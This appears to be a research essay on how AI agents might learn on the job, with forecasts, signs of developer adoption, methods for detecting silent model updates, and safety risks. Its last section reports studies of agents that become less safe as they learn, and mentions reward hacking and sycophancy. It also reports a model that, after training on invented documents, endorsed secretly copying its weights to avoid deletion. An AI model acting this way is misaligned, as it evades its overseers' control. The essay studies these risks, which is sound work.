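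| Zvi Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skills and context solve it well enough, and this becomes clear within the year |

Patel expects a late date mainly because he thinks most jobs consist of small skills specific to one workplace. A biologist, for example, has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of immune cell, based on how that laboratory prepares its slides. A developer could train a model to do this, but nobody will build a training pipeline for every such task. Patel also takes the labs' spending as a sign that they privately expect slow progress. If models were about to learn on the job, the labs would have little reason to pay for environments that teach models to use Excel. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast that continual learning is a major bottleneck, but that is not a forecast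 of a date or a route.

By June 2026, Patel was arguing more directly for weight updates, saying that even if an agent became brilliant within a session, its experience would be wasted unless the lessons got back into the weights. Mowshowitz reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that new models are released so often that a customer who trains lessons into one model's weights has to start again every few months or stay a model behind.

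Amodei mentioned "some evidence" without describing it, so outsiders can't evaluate his remark. Douglas's prediction is easier to judge because less than four weeks of 2026 remain. Agents did get better at using their own history. In February the policy writer Dean Ball described Claude Opus 4.6 finding a data problem from an unrelated project two months earlier and planning around it, much as a software engineer would. But the best system in Continual Learning Bench, which used a model from early 2026, achieved only about a quarter of the improvement possible from experience. None of the three large developers has announced frequent updates to its main model's weights, and Google's latest method for moving experience into weights is still at the research stage. Douglas was wrong if "satisfying" means learning as an employee does, but about half right if it means remembering enough to be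 useful.

Patel's prediction for 2026 was more accurate. Anthropic and OpenAI both released processes that improve an agent's memory between sessions, though they call this dreaming. Mowshowitz was right about the method, since developers shipped skills and context, but whether these are "plenty good enough" depends on the job.

### Markets, a survey and a poll

In May 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 57% chance that a leading model would learn through its weights before 2028 (*Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?*). To qualify, updates must happen automatically during or after sessions and build on one another, and weekly batches don't count. An adapter for each user would qualify, so the 57% covers more than updates to shared weights. The market had 12 traders, one of whom offered to bet 10,000 units of play money against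 it at even odds.

Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?* stood at 25% in March with three traders. Its title and rules give different deadlines. A third market, Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, stood at 40% in October 2025. It concerned a conceptual advance in learning from context, so even an accurate price would not be evidence about weight-based learning. These markets are so small that their prices mostly reflect the opinions of a few enthusiasts.

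The survey in *Perspectives on continual learning* is also small, with answers from seven AI safety researchers. Five gave less than a 50% chance of widespread continual learning agents within three years. One of the five gave 40%, but would have given 65% for working prototypes that were not widely used because of cost, reliability or security. Another expected widespread agents to take 10 to 15 years. Two respondents thought the survey's definition seemed to require weight updates, so some of the pessimism may not apply to written memory.

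Herbie Bradley polled Twitter users on a question much closer to the six-month milestone, asking how the first AI able to step into a knowledge worker's job would learn. Most chose text files plus retrieval. The poll is weak evidence because anyone who saw it could vote and nobody had to give a reason. Many people who follow AI closely also use coding agents that keep such files, so voters may have been extrapolating from tools they already use.

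### Can notes and new versions do the job?

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 forum post, argues in detail that they can. After each task, the agent writes a few short memories that stay in its context window and longer documentation that it can look up. When a new model comes out, it inherits both and starts by correcting and shortening them.

The post includes a rough budget. Suppose the window holds a million tokens, the agent needs half of them for the task at hand, and it does ten tasks a day. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of permanent memories, the other half fills up in

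500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

OpenAI and Anthropic typically took about two months to replace their flagship models in 2026, so the agent would run out of space slightly before the next model was released. But 1,000 tokens per task is a lot if most memories only point to a document. At 100 tokens per task, the space would last 500 days.

Developers can also train models to write better notes. The post suggests letting one copy of a model finish a task and write notes, then scoring how well fresh copies do on further tasks with those notes. Most of these tasks would be similar to the first, but some would be unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore a note. The unrelated tasks address the failure in the bug-repair experiment, where a good rule did harm outside its own family of bugs. The author hadn't tested the method, but expected this kind of learning to become quite useful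 over 2026 and 2027.

Samuel Knoche, who created the first two markets, argues that weight-based learning may be closer than most people assume. Models already store vast knowledge in their weights and learn quickly from context, and lack only a way to move what they learn from context into their weights. Knoche sees this as an overhang, meaning that abilities could jump once someone builds a way to do this. But Knoche expects personal weights to arrive slowly, because serving a different model to each user is expensive. The first uses would be updates that a developer computes offline and shares among many users, and perhaps custom models for companies that can pay for them. The evidence comes mainly from Google's Hope and an earlier design, Titans. Google has tested both only in small models, so they are better evidence that weight-based learning is possible than that it will come soon.

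### Does open-ended learning need weight changes?

If notes can't support some kinds of learning at all, their head start matters less. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain and AI safety, argues this in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and in replies to readers. The argument has five steps:

1. Open-ended learning means building new concepts on top of other new concepts, as people did when they invented mathematics. Keeping track of facts is a much smaller achievement.
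2. A frozen model has to make sense of its whole context with the same weights every time it writes a token. It has a fixed number of layers for this, and what the upper layers work out can reach the lower layers of the next step only through the token just written.
3. Some concepts depend on a chain of others. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. A whole unfamiliar field needs more links than the model can work through in one step.
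4. Notes don't solve this, because they are simply more text. A model that can't understand the textbook won't understand its own notes on the textbook either.
5. Training a model to imitate a learner doesn't solve it. The imitator's weights also freeze, and its temporary activity would have to reproduce what millions of weight changes did in the original.

Byrnes concludes that only a learning algorithm that keeps changing the weights can go on building new understanding. He imagines a model trained on data with all linear algebra removed. Someone puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asks hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail however long it reasoned, while a person with the same books would succeed after some weeks because her brain would change as she read.

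One reader disputes the third and fourth steps. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can perform up to L × T steps in sequence, far more than L. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and keep a useful representation of the idea in the cache for use when processing later tokens. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that help. Byrnes answers that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model still processes them with the same weights at each new step. They disagree about whether any explanation, however well suited to the model, could be good enough, and nobody has tested this.

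Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) came fairly close in *Introducing talkie*. They trained a model with 13 billion weights on text from before 1931, then tested whether such models could write Python after seeing a few example programs. With 100 attempts per problem, the old-text models solved far fewer problems than matching models trained on the web. The old-text models' correct programs were all either one line long or small changes to an example. In one case, the model turned a cipher's encoding program into a decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly with scale.

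This supports Byrnes's view of how large the difficulty is and the reader's view of its direction. But the models were small by frontier standards and saw example programs instead of a textbook, so the result is weak evidence for either side. *CL-bench* (2026), which is separate from Continual Learning Bench, tests stronger models on tasks that need new knowledge supplied in the context. The best model solved 23.7% of them. The low score could reflect a permanent limit or a skill that developers have barely trained.

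Even if Byrnes is right, a useful employee may not need this kind of learning. The retailer's agent already understands cents, dollars, databases and refunds, and has to learn only how one company combines them. Byrnes similarly thinks that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do many eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new. But he expects frozen models to struggle at companies whose software has layers of home-made concepts that appear nowhere on the internet. How soon an agent could reach the six-month milestone using notes therefore depends partly on how many jobs involve such concepts.

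Byrnes's argument also doesn't favour online updates as developers now practise them. He doubts that language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights without outside help, and he expects brain-like AI with a different learning algorithm. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt notes than to expect one of the other four routes to come first.

### How text memory could lock itself in

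An early lead for text could also make it harder to replace. Developers are building agents that store lessons in files, share files with other agents, and let people search them to find out why something went wrong. A weight-based method would have to learn enough better than text to make up for the tools and habits that no longer worked. Harrington and colleagues note in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that researchers already treat continual learning largely as a problem of managing context.

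Rapid releases strengthen this effect. Anthropic and OpenAI released five models in the last nine days of September 2026 (Last Week in AI, 2026). The cloud company Vercel found that models on its service have a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*. If a model's use halved every six weeks, only 5% would remain after six months, the period in which an agent is supposed to become experienced. A company can give its notes to the next model the same day, but it would have to retrain an adapter. However, Vercel's customers can switch models unusually easily. A bank that spends months approving each model would have more time to benefit from an adapter.

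Lock-in also has limits. Notes and logs are good training data, so a company could keep text as its master copy and use it to train a new adapter for each model. A large enough gain in ability would also justify replacing the tools. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed call catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. If they are right, weight updates could lose one of their main drawbacks, though the evidence so far comes mostly from small models.

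### The case for a mixture

In *Position*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should use both text and weights. They propose a core model with a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory for lessons from earlier ones. While the agent works, it learns by adding to long-term memory. Whenever enough experience has built up, it stops work and trains the core model on what it has stored.

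Rare updates give the model fewer chances to forget, and moving lessons into weights keeps the store from growing indefinitely. Dorovatas and colleagues also point out that storing raw video or a robot's sensor data for retrieval would be very expensive. Their paper proposes a design but doesn't test it.

Google has tested something similar on a small scale. In October 2026 Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni described a model with a "sleep" phase, in which it takes no requests. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the system adds low-rank weights, trains them to hold what the model's short-term memory picked up during use, and clears that memory for new material. The model then trains on examples it has generated itself, after a filter has removed the less useful ones. When it learned several unfamiliar languages in turn,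 it lost almost nothing of the earlier ones. The mathematics tests used a model with 8 billion weights, so it is not yet known whether the method works for a frontier model in daily use.

A mixture of text notes and weight changes seems the most likely design in the long run, but it may not be the first to match a human worker. Agents already keep notes, and developers will add weight changes only when notes are no longer enough. In February 2026 the economist Samuel Hammond expected future systems to turn the contents of the cache into small weight changes that developers could check against the old model. But he also thought this might add little while companies kept releasing smarter models every few months.

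### Could AI research shorten the wait?

Kokotajlo's date is earlier because he expects research to speed up once AI can write code better than the best programmers. He thinks methods that would take until 2032 at the current pace would then arrive years sooner. *AI 2027*, written in 2025, describes a leading model that updates its weights daily by early 2027. The company in the scenario could do this without telling the public, so the prediction could be right even if no real company announces such a model.

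Patel finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give machines that ability. A comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* makes the good reply that the AI only has to speed up the ordinary work of writing code and running experiments, and people can supply what it lacks. That could compress 5 to 15 years of progress into 1 to 3.

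The gain depends on how much of the wait consists of research that AI can speed up. If that share is f, and research becomes s times as fast, a wait of W years shrinks to

W × (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose people would otherwise need eight years, with three quarters of that time spent on research that AI makes five times as fast. The wait would fall to 3.2 years. Even infinitely fast research would leave two years, because someone still has to watch agents work for months and check whether what they learned was right. Weight-based methods would probably gain more than notes, since they have more unsolved problems. But the same research would also improve notes and bring new versions sooner, so faster research affects when the methods arrive more than which one arrives first.

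Developers may also choose to slow down. According to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026), Amodei has called for legally required pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of AI. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it to speed up further research. A law requiring longer pauses would rule out weekly weight updates if it counted each one as a new generation. If it counted only large new models, developers might update existing models more often while they waited.

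### A forecast for each milestone

Retrieval memory has reached wide use (about 95% confidence). Periodic retraining has the next best claim to being first, because developers were using feedback from chats to train new versions before memory became standard. But the next version a retailer receives rarely includes what its own agent learned. The order could reverse under a stricter test, such as a measured improvement for most users, because developers have published little evidence that memory passes it.

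For the six-month milestone, these estimates assume that agents do reach it by learning on the job:

| Route whose removal would hurt most | Probability |
|---|---|
| Retrieval memory | 60% |
| Adapters | 20% |
| Online weight updates | 10% |
| Long context | 5% |
| Periodic retraining | 5% |

Retrieval memory is the most likely to come first because much of what an experienced employee knows is private, changeable and easy to record in notes. Even if agents combined several mechanisms, losing the notes would probably hurt their performance most. Adapters come next because companies can train them on results from their own work. Long context costs too much over six months, and new model versions rarely contain one company's lessons. The milestone could plausibly arrive between Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028 and Patel's of 2032, or later. This order would change if agents with good notes stopped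 improving after the first month or two while agents with adapters kept improving. If a frontier-sized model failed the linear algebra experiment, that would also count against notes, provided that many ordinary jobs turned out to need new concepts.

Frequent updates to a frontier model's shared weights have perhaps a 15% chance of starting by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2031. The 15% is far below Manifold's 57%, partly because that market also accepts personal adapters and partly because seven months have passed without a public sign of either. Slow testing, limits on business data and the small gains at Cursor also make an early start less likely. Confidence in these dates is low, because Cursor has already shown that the technique works and a single company could decide to use it. Much faster testing or stronger pressure from a rival would bring the date forward.

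## What signs would show that a developer is adopting a particular route?

A developer could start updating its main model's weights every few days without announcing it. But it would first have to hire engineers, secure the right to train on customers' data and find a way to release checkpoints quickly, and outsiders can see signs of some of this work. Most of these signs also have ordinary explanations, so the value of a sign depends on how much more often it appears when a developer is adopting the route than when the developer is not.

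### How much a single sign should count

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is preparing online weight updates. The developer then advertises for engineers who can turn live user feedback into training rewards. The analyst guesses that 60% of developers preparing online updates would post such an advertisement, and that 20% of the rest would too, since they also want better feedback for their next release. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

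(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

The rule is easier to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × P(sign | adopting) / P(sign | not adopting)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio, and here it is 60/20 = 3. It turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9, which is again 25%. Another sign of the same strength would raise the estimate to 50%, but only if it were independent of the first. Ten advertisements from one hiring drive are little more evidence than one. The analyst should also lower the estimate when an expected sign doesn't appear. If the developer posts no such advertisement, the ratio is 40/80, or one half, and the estimate falls from 10% to about 5%.

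A sign can also show that a developer is learning from deployment without showing how. If 50% of developers expanding their periodic retraining would post the same advertisement, developers adopting online updates are only 1.2 times as likely to post it, so the advertisement barely helps the analyst choose between the two routes.

### What each route leaves in public view

Orders for memory hardware are the earliest sign of a move to long context, because companies book computing capacity years ahead. They are also the least specific sign, because a developer with more users needs more memory whichever route it takes. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, but these totals don't show how much of the hardware will hold caches.

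Context window sizes and prices are more informative, though they appear only at launch. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists a price of $12.50 per million tokens written to Astra's cache, a quarter more than for ordinary input. A developer that wanted customers to keep months of work in context would probably cut the charges for writing and storing text as well as for reading it. Cheaper reads alone would be a weaker sign, because they help any agent that rereads the same instructions at every step.

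New interfaces for storing, exporting and deleting memories are a weak sign that a developer is relying more heavily on retrieval memory. They would appear in its documentation at launch, but the main assistants already have memory, and privacy law gives developers another reason to offer these tools. Training models to manage stored information is a better sign. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Knowledge Team* is for engineers who would design new ways of organising information and train models to use them. Such work could reach products within a year, though it may concern companies' existing documents more than an agent's own notes. OpenAI's *Engineering* page lists an October 2026 post on scaling storage for over a billion ChatGPT users, but this is probably a false alarm, because that many people would fill a lot of storage with chats and files even if ChatGPT remembered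 nothing.

The clearest sign that a developer is adopting the adapter route would be a model name that belongs to one customer, with a hosting fee and terms on who can keep or delete the trained weights. Outsiders would see these at launch, or slightly earlier in a limited trial. The use of adapters alone would not be enough evidence, because adapters can be divided by task instead of by customer. Founder Park describes one such model, Mind Lab's Macaron V1, which puts four adapters on a frozen model, each for a kind of task such as coding or conversation. Customer adapters could also be a step towards updating shared weights. The blog Pathways AI suggests that a lab could let each user's agent learn separately and then repeatedly average the agents' weights to improve the general model.

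Developers need permission to periodically retrain on more deployment data, so changes to contracts should come months before the resulting model. If a developer began training on business customers' sessions by default, that would be strong evidence of a move to retraining or online updates. Storing data for longer is weaker evidence on its own. Zvi notes that Anthropic's filing discusses data-retention issues with Fable, but developers also keep records to investigate misuse.

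Faster releases are easy to see but hard to interpret, because competition, extra computing power and smaller models can all shorten the gaps between them. Gaps can also lengthen for reasons unrelated to the developer's route. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a new base model for over a month to improve security.

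### Watching one version name for changes

Online updates would leave a more distinctive trace, because a model would keep changing while its name stayed the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to detect this. They send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to its likeliest next tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server processes each request alongside different ones. The researchers therefore average them over several requests and compare two periods:

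S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here n is the number of tokens compared, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods. If S is much larger than normal variation would produce, something has changed. In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one model every hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

In 2025 the team monitored 189 model endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests) from 10 providers. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. If changes occurred at random at that rate, the chance of four or more at one endpoint in a month would be about one in a million. A model updated every week would change about four times a month, so a steady run of changes would be strong evidence of such updates. The evidence would be much weaker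 than the one-in-a-million figure suggests, though, because a move to new servers could also cause several changes in one month.

The absence of changes at OpenAI is weaker evidence, because the researchers ignored small shifts to avoid false alarms. They also compared each day with the one before, and a five-hour loop would blur the difference by putting about five checkpoints into each day. Comparing today's responses with those from several weeks ago would work better. Adapters are even harder to detect. In one small model, a LoRA training step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a full fine-tuning step. If each customer had a separate adapter, a tester using their own account might see no change.

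Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works without them by finding prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the weights can alter which one the model usually writes. These prompts may stop working after a change, so *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for every model, which makes long records easier to compare.

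Even a confirmed change in behaviour may not come from a change in the weights. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new instruction to be brief, which hurt its coding. The bug made Claude seem forgetful, and an outsider could have mistaken this for catastrophic forgetting. Anthropic's API was unaffected, so comparing it with the product would have helped rule out a change to the weights they share.

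### Hiring, research papers and official documents

Some signs show that a company is interested in continual learning but not which route it prefers. Job advertisements can appear a year before a product, but many describe work that any route would require. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026), for instance, advertises a job training the models that customers use.

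A developer may also stop publishing research on a method it is about to rely on, because it then has a reason to keep the method secret. Papers can also stop because researchers change jobs or subjects, so a gap of a few months is weak evidence. A year without papers from a team that used to publish regularly would be more informative.

New wording in a system card or safety framework is probably the best of these shared signs. A developer that planned online updates would need to state how far a model could change before another full evaluation. Securities filings are less useful because companies list many remote risks to protect themselves legally. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a warning that new models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. That warning concerns AI that helps build its successors. Zvi uses "closing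 the loop" for the same plan, though the phrase could easily suggest a model that learns from its users.

### Ranking the signs

The ratios below are rough judgements of how much more likely each sign is if a developer is adopting the route than if it isn't. Developers already use retrieval memory and retraining, so adopting either of these means relying on it for much more of what agents learn.

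| Sign | Route | When it appears | Likelihood ratio | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour keeps changing several times a month under one version name | Online updates | After updates begin | 20 | New servers, settings or instructions |
| Model names, hosting fees and deletion terms for one customer's weights | Adapters | At launch | 10 | Fine-tuning that a customer orders once |
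| Limits on weight changes between evaluations | Online updates or adapters | Weeks to months before | 8 | Plans for a method the developer never uses |
| Training on business sessions by default | Retraining or online updates | Months before | 6 | Storing data only to detect misuse |
| Work on training models to manage notes | Retrieval memory | Up to a year before | 4 | Better search of company documents |
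| Hiring for rewards based on live feedback | Online updates or retraining | Up to a year before | 3 | Building simulated users |
| Larger windows with cheaper cache writing and storage | Long context | At launch | 3 | General price cuts |
| New tools to store, export and delete memories | Retrieval memory | At launch | 2 | Compliance with privacy law |
| A research team stops publishing | Online updates or adapters | Up to a year before | 2 | Staff leaving |
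| Shorter gaps between releases | Retraining | As releases speed up | 1.5 | Competition or smaller models |
| Buying a company that specialises in fine-tuning | Adapters or retraining | Up to a year before | 1.5 | Hiring its staff for other work |
| Larger orders for memory hardware | Long context | Years before | 1.2 | More users |

The strongest signs tend to come last. A safety team that waited to see repeated changes to a model under one version name would learn about online updates only after those updates had reached users. Changes to data terms and safety frameworks are probably the most useful signs to watch, because they are fairly specific and appear early enough to allow some preparation.

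### Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in 2026

Anthropic has released shared memory stores and a process that tidies them, and it cut the price of reading cached text by 80% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Its job advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Knowledge Foundations* (2026) describes a team that builds training environments for searching and using workplace documents. Another, for a *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator*, calls for training on "real organizational data and workflows". Anthropic's draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that model names in Anthropic's API have referred to fixed versions since the Claude 4.6 generation.

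Anthropic's agents most likely keep private lessons in text, while general office skills reach the weights through new versions. The models' fixed names are evidence against online updates to them. But those names don't cover Anthropic's chat apps, and none of the seven companies with chatbots in Abraham and Bucknall's sample disclosed exactly which version its chatbot was running.

OpenAI has released a background process that updates ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) advises businesses to adjust their prompts and skills. According to Last Week in AI, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, after removing identifying details. Between May and November 2026, the company changed the model behind the name "chat-latest" five times.

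OpenAI can therefore turn complaints into tests, and it could use much of the same process to prepare training data for either retraining or online updates. If it began updating weights online, "chat-latest" would be a natural place to start, because developers who use that name already accept changes. The current pace of changes is still much closer to that of periodic retraining than to that of online updates.

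In October, Zvi noted that Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after Argon, though customers had to wait longer to use it. Google's documentation says that automatically updated model names always point to the latest stable model. Also in October, Google researchers published work on a model that stores recent experience in its weights during a "sleep" phase.

The public evidence from Google's products fits rapid retraining. Google's research makes later weight updates more plausible, but the fact that Google still publishes this research is slight evidence that it isn't about to release a product that depends on such updates.

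Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek had used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten releases over 19 months, or about one every two months. DeepSeek recorded them in its release notes, so this looks like periodic retraining even though the name stayed the same. The history stops around the end of 2025, so it is weaker evidence about the company's current plans. Where DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, outsiders can also run the published version themselves and compare it with the one DeepSeek serves.

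None of this evidence justifies raising the 15% estimate for online updates to a frontier model by the end of 2027.

### What start-ups can reveal

Start-up funding shows what investors expect customers to buy, and most of it currently supports specialised models for businesses. Trajectory retrains open models on the failures its customers report. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) reported a first round of $15 million in May. The company has since raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round*. Its customers include Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Decagon, which makes customer-service agents. Lawyers and other specialists can define good work, which may ease the shortage of reliable feedback that limits adapters.

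Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, is among Trajectory's backers, but this doesn't show what Google itself will do. Hiring can also be a misleading sign of a developer's plans. Google DeepMind hired Ronak Malde along with other researchers from the coding start-up Windsurf, but Malde then left to co-found Trajectory.

Founder Park reports that Sutton started Oak Lab in July 2026 to work on cheap, efficient continual learning in very large agents. The same month, Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open model meant mainly for customers to fine-tune. Acquisitions also suggest demand for customised models. The data security company Rubrik bought Predibase in 2025, and Datadog, which sells monitoring software, bought Adaptive ML in June 2026. Neither buyer develops frontier models, so these purchases are weak evidence of what Anthropic, OpenAI or Google plan to do.

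Companies use the label "continual learning" for different mechanisms, so it is weak evidence that a developer is adopting any particular one. RELAI (2026) uses it for a service whose fixes may change a prompt, a memory, a workflow or the agent's code. Datawizz (2026) sells "Continuous Learning" that turns production data into training updates and tests each one before release, which is closer to periodic retraining than to online weight updates. Noeri, which raised $110 million in November, revises instructions, changes how its systems use tools and retrains some models when necessary, according to Inc. Russia. An analyst who counted all funding for such companies as evidence for online weight updates would greatly overestimate the chances of that mechanism.

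### What developers could disclose

Outsiders can't see how much of a new model's training came from deployment, whether two customers are using the same weights, or whether staff have an internal model that learns continuously. They often can't tell which model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers, and none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it served was the one described in its safety evaluation. Six had terms that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it.

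They propose three triggers for disclosure. A large change in capability or refusals would require a new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt would go into a public log. They also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

These triggers would show that a product had changed, but not always by which route. Developers could make the route clear by reporting how many times they had changed a model's weights since its last full evaluation, how old the deployment data was when they trained on it, and whether the changes applied to all users. The report should include models that only employees use.

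Developers could also publish a content hash, a short code computed from a model's files that changes when the files do. The hosting company Replicate already identifies its deployments this way. A hash that changed every five hours would expose an online loop without revealing the weights. But outsiders couldn't confirm that the published hash matched a private model, so an auditor with access would have to check it.

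Developers may resist reporting because it costs money and could reveal their methods to rivals. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI published data on how much of its research is done by AI agents, and called for other AI companies to be required to disclose similar progress. The number of times a developer has updated a model's weights would be much simpler to publish.

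## How do the risks differ from one route to another?

A developer usually gives a model its safety training near the end, tests the result and then freezes the weights, so no later training can undo the safety work. Periodic retraining keeps this advantage because the developer can repeat the safety training and the tests for every version. The other routes weaken it. The retailer's agent, for example, would learn to refuse harmful requests and then learn from months of sales files, refunds and complaints that nobody had chosen with safety in mind.

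In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, another post in their 2026 sequence, Subramani and colleagues describe three ways an agent's goals could change: it could learn from unselected data, keep the results of its own reflection, or pick up values from other agents. They consider all three much more dangerous when updates are neither legible nor bounded.

### Learning from unselected experience

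Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward cheating and add examples of good conduct. An agent that learns on the job in effect goes through another stage of training, which rewards whatever completes the task. Subramani and colleagues compare this with people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales. Cursor's reward hacks and GPT-4o's flattery show that feedback from users can also make a model behave worse. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that caution often reduces performance somewhat, so learning that rewards performance alone tends to make an agent less cautious.

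Even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) used LoRA to train Llama-3-8B successively on writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. The original model complied with 5.8% of 240 harmful requests. After training on all three tasks, it complied with an average of 33.5% across the six possible task orders. The order mattered a lot, and compliance averaged 47.7% when science questions came last. After training on science questions alone, the model complied with only 10.4%, so a developer who tested it only then would have badly underestimated the danger.

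An agent can become less safe even when its weights are frozen. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through a set of software problems three times and write down useful strategies. With these notes in its context, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same tendency in seven models whose notes came only from harmless tasks. On a test of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 37% to 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. With extra instructions of the same length in place of the notes, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the longer prompt was not the cause. The notes mostly described how to complete a task and rarely when to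 stop, which seems to have made the agents more inclined to act. Adding records of refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse some harmless requests.

The two channels may also fail at different speeds. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, models that trained on their own data became less safe gradually over 200 steps. A simulated customer service agent with a memory stayed safe for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It generalized from this that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. This was one simulation with 10 test questions, so it shows that sudden failure is possible but not how common it is.

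Good initial training may still hold up better than these results suggest. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about character training, which gives a model stable values and a consistent personality. A developer could also repeat a little of this training before each update. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results offer some support. When they also trained Llama to match its original outputs on 500 safety examples, it complied with only 4.9% of harmful requests and refused harmless ones about as often as before. But this method also preserves a model's faults. Mistral-7B complied with 52.1% of harmful requests at the start and still complied with 46.7% afterward.

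These experiments measured refusals and unsafe actions, which can change while an agent's goals stay the same. The evidence that learning can make agents less safe is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it gives them new goals. Online weight updates and self-updating adapters carry the most risk here, because the developer has the least control over what the model learns. Retrieval memory carries a moderate risk, and long context carries a similar risk that ends with the session. Periodic retraining lets the developer select the data before training, although this selection can fail, as it did with GPT-4o.

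### Reflection that persists

An agent's goals could also change because it thinks about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls it "value systematization" when an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. People do this when they move from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism, which judges every action by its effect on total welfare. The result may be appalling, or it may be admirable, such as greater concern for animals.

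Subramani and colleagues expect several things to prompt such reflection. An agent told to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where it can't fully be both, and may decide that one matters more. It may face situations where nobody has said what people would want. It may also change its mind about a basic question, such as what consciousness is, and revise any values that depended on the old answer. Developers may also encourage reflection. Anthropic, for example, hopes that Claude will examine its values and endorse them as its own.

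Retrieval memory can preserve these conclusions after a session ends, but usually as sentences that a person can read and delete. Adapters and online updates are the more serious concern because they could preserve the conclusions in a form nobody can read. Periodic retraining would preserve them only if the developer trained on sessions that contained them.

There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen often. An agent can work out how to fix a broken import without asking whether imports are worth fixing, and developers can train it not to question its instructions. Subramani and colleagues reply that planning involves asking whether each subgoal is worth pursuing, so the agent will have a habit of questioning goals anyway. An agent with that habit could reflect on its deeper values, but it wouldn't necessarily reject them. If training has instilled good values firmly enough, reflection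 might strengthen them.

The closest experiment tested whether a new belief changes a model's behaviour. *Learning New Facts Can Change LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes training Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents in which a research consortium concludes in 2027 that the most advanced language models are moral persons. In interviews about AI welfare, the trained model made strong claims about its own moral worth, although the consortium's finding covered only 11 other models. In one interview it endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. But in five workplace scenarios, including one where it learned it was about to be shut down, it behaved much like the original model.

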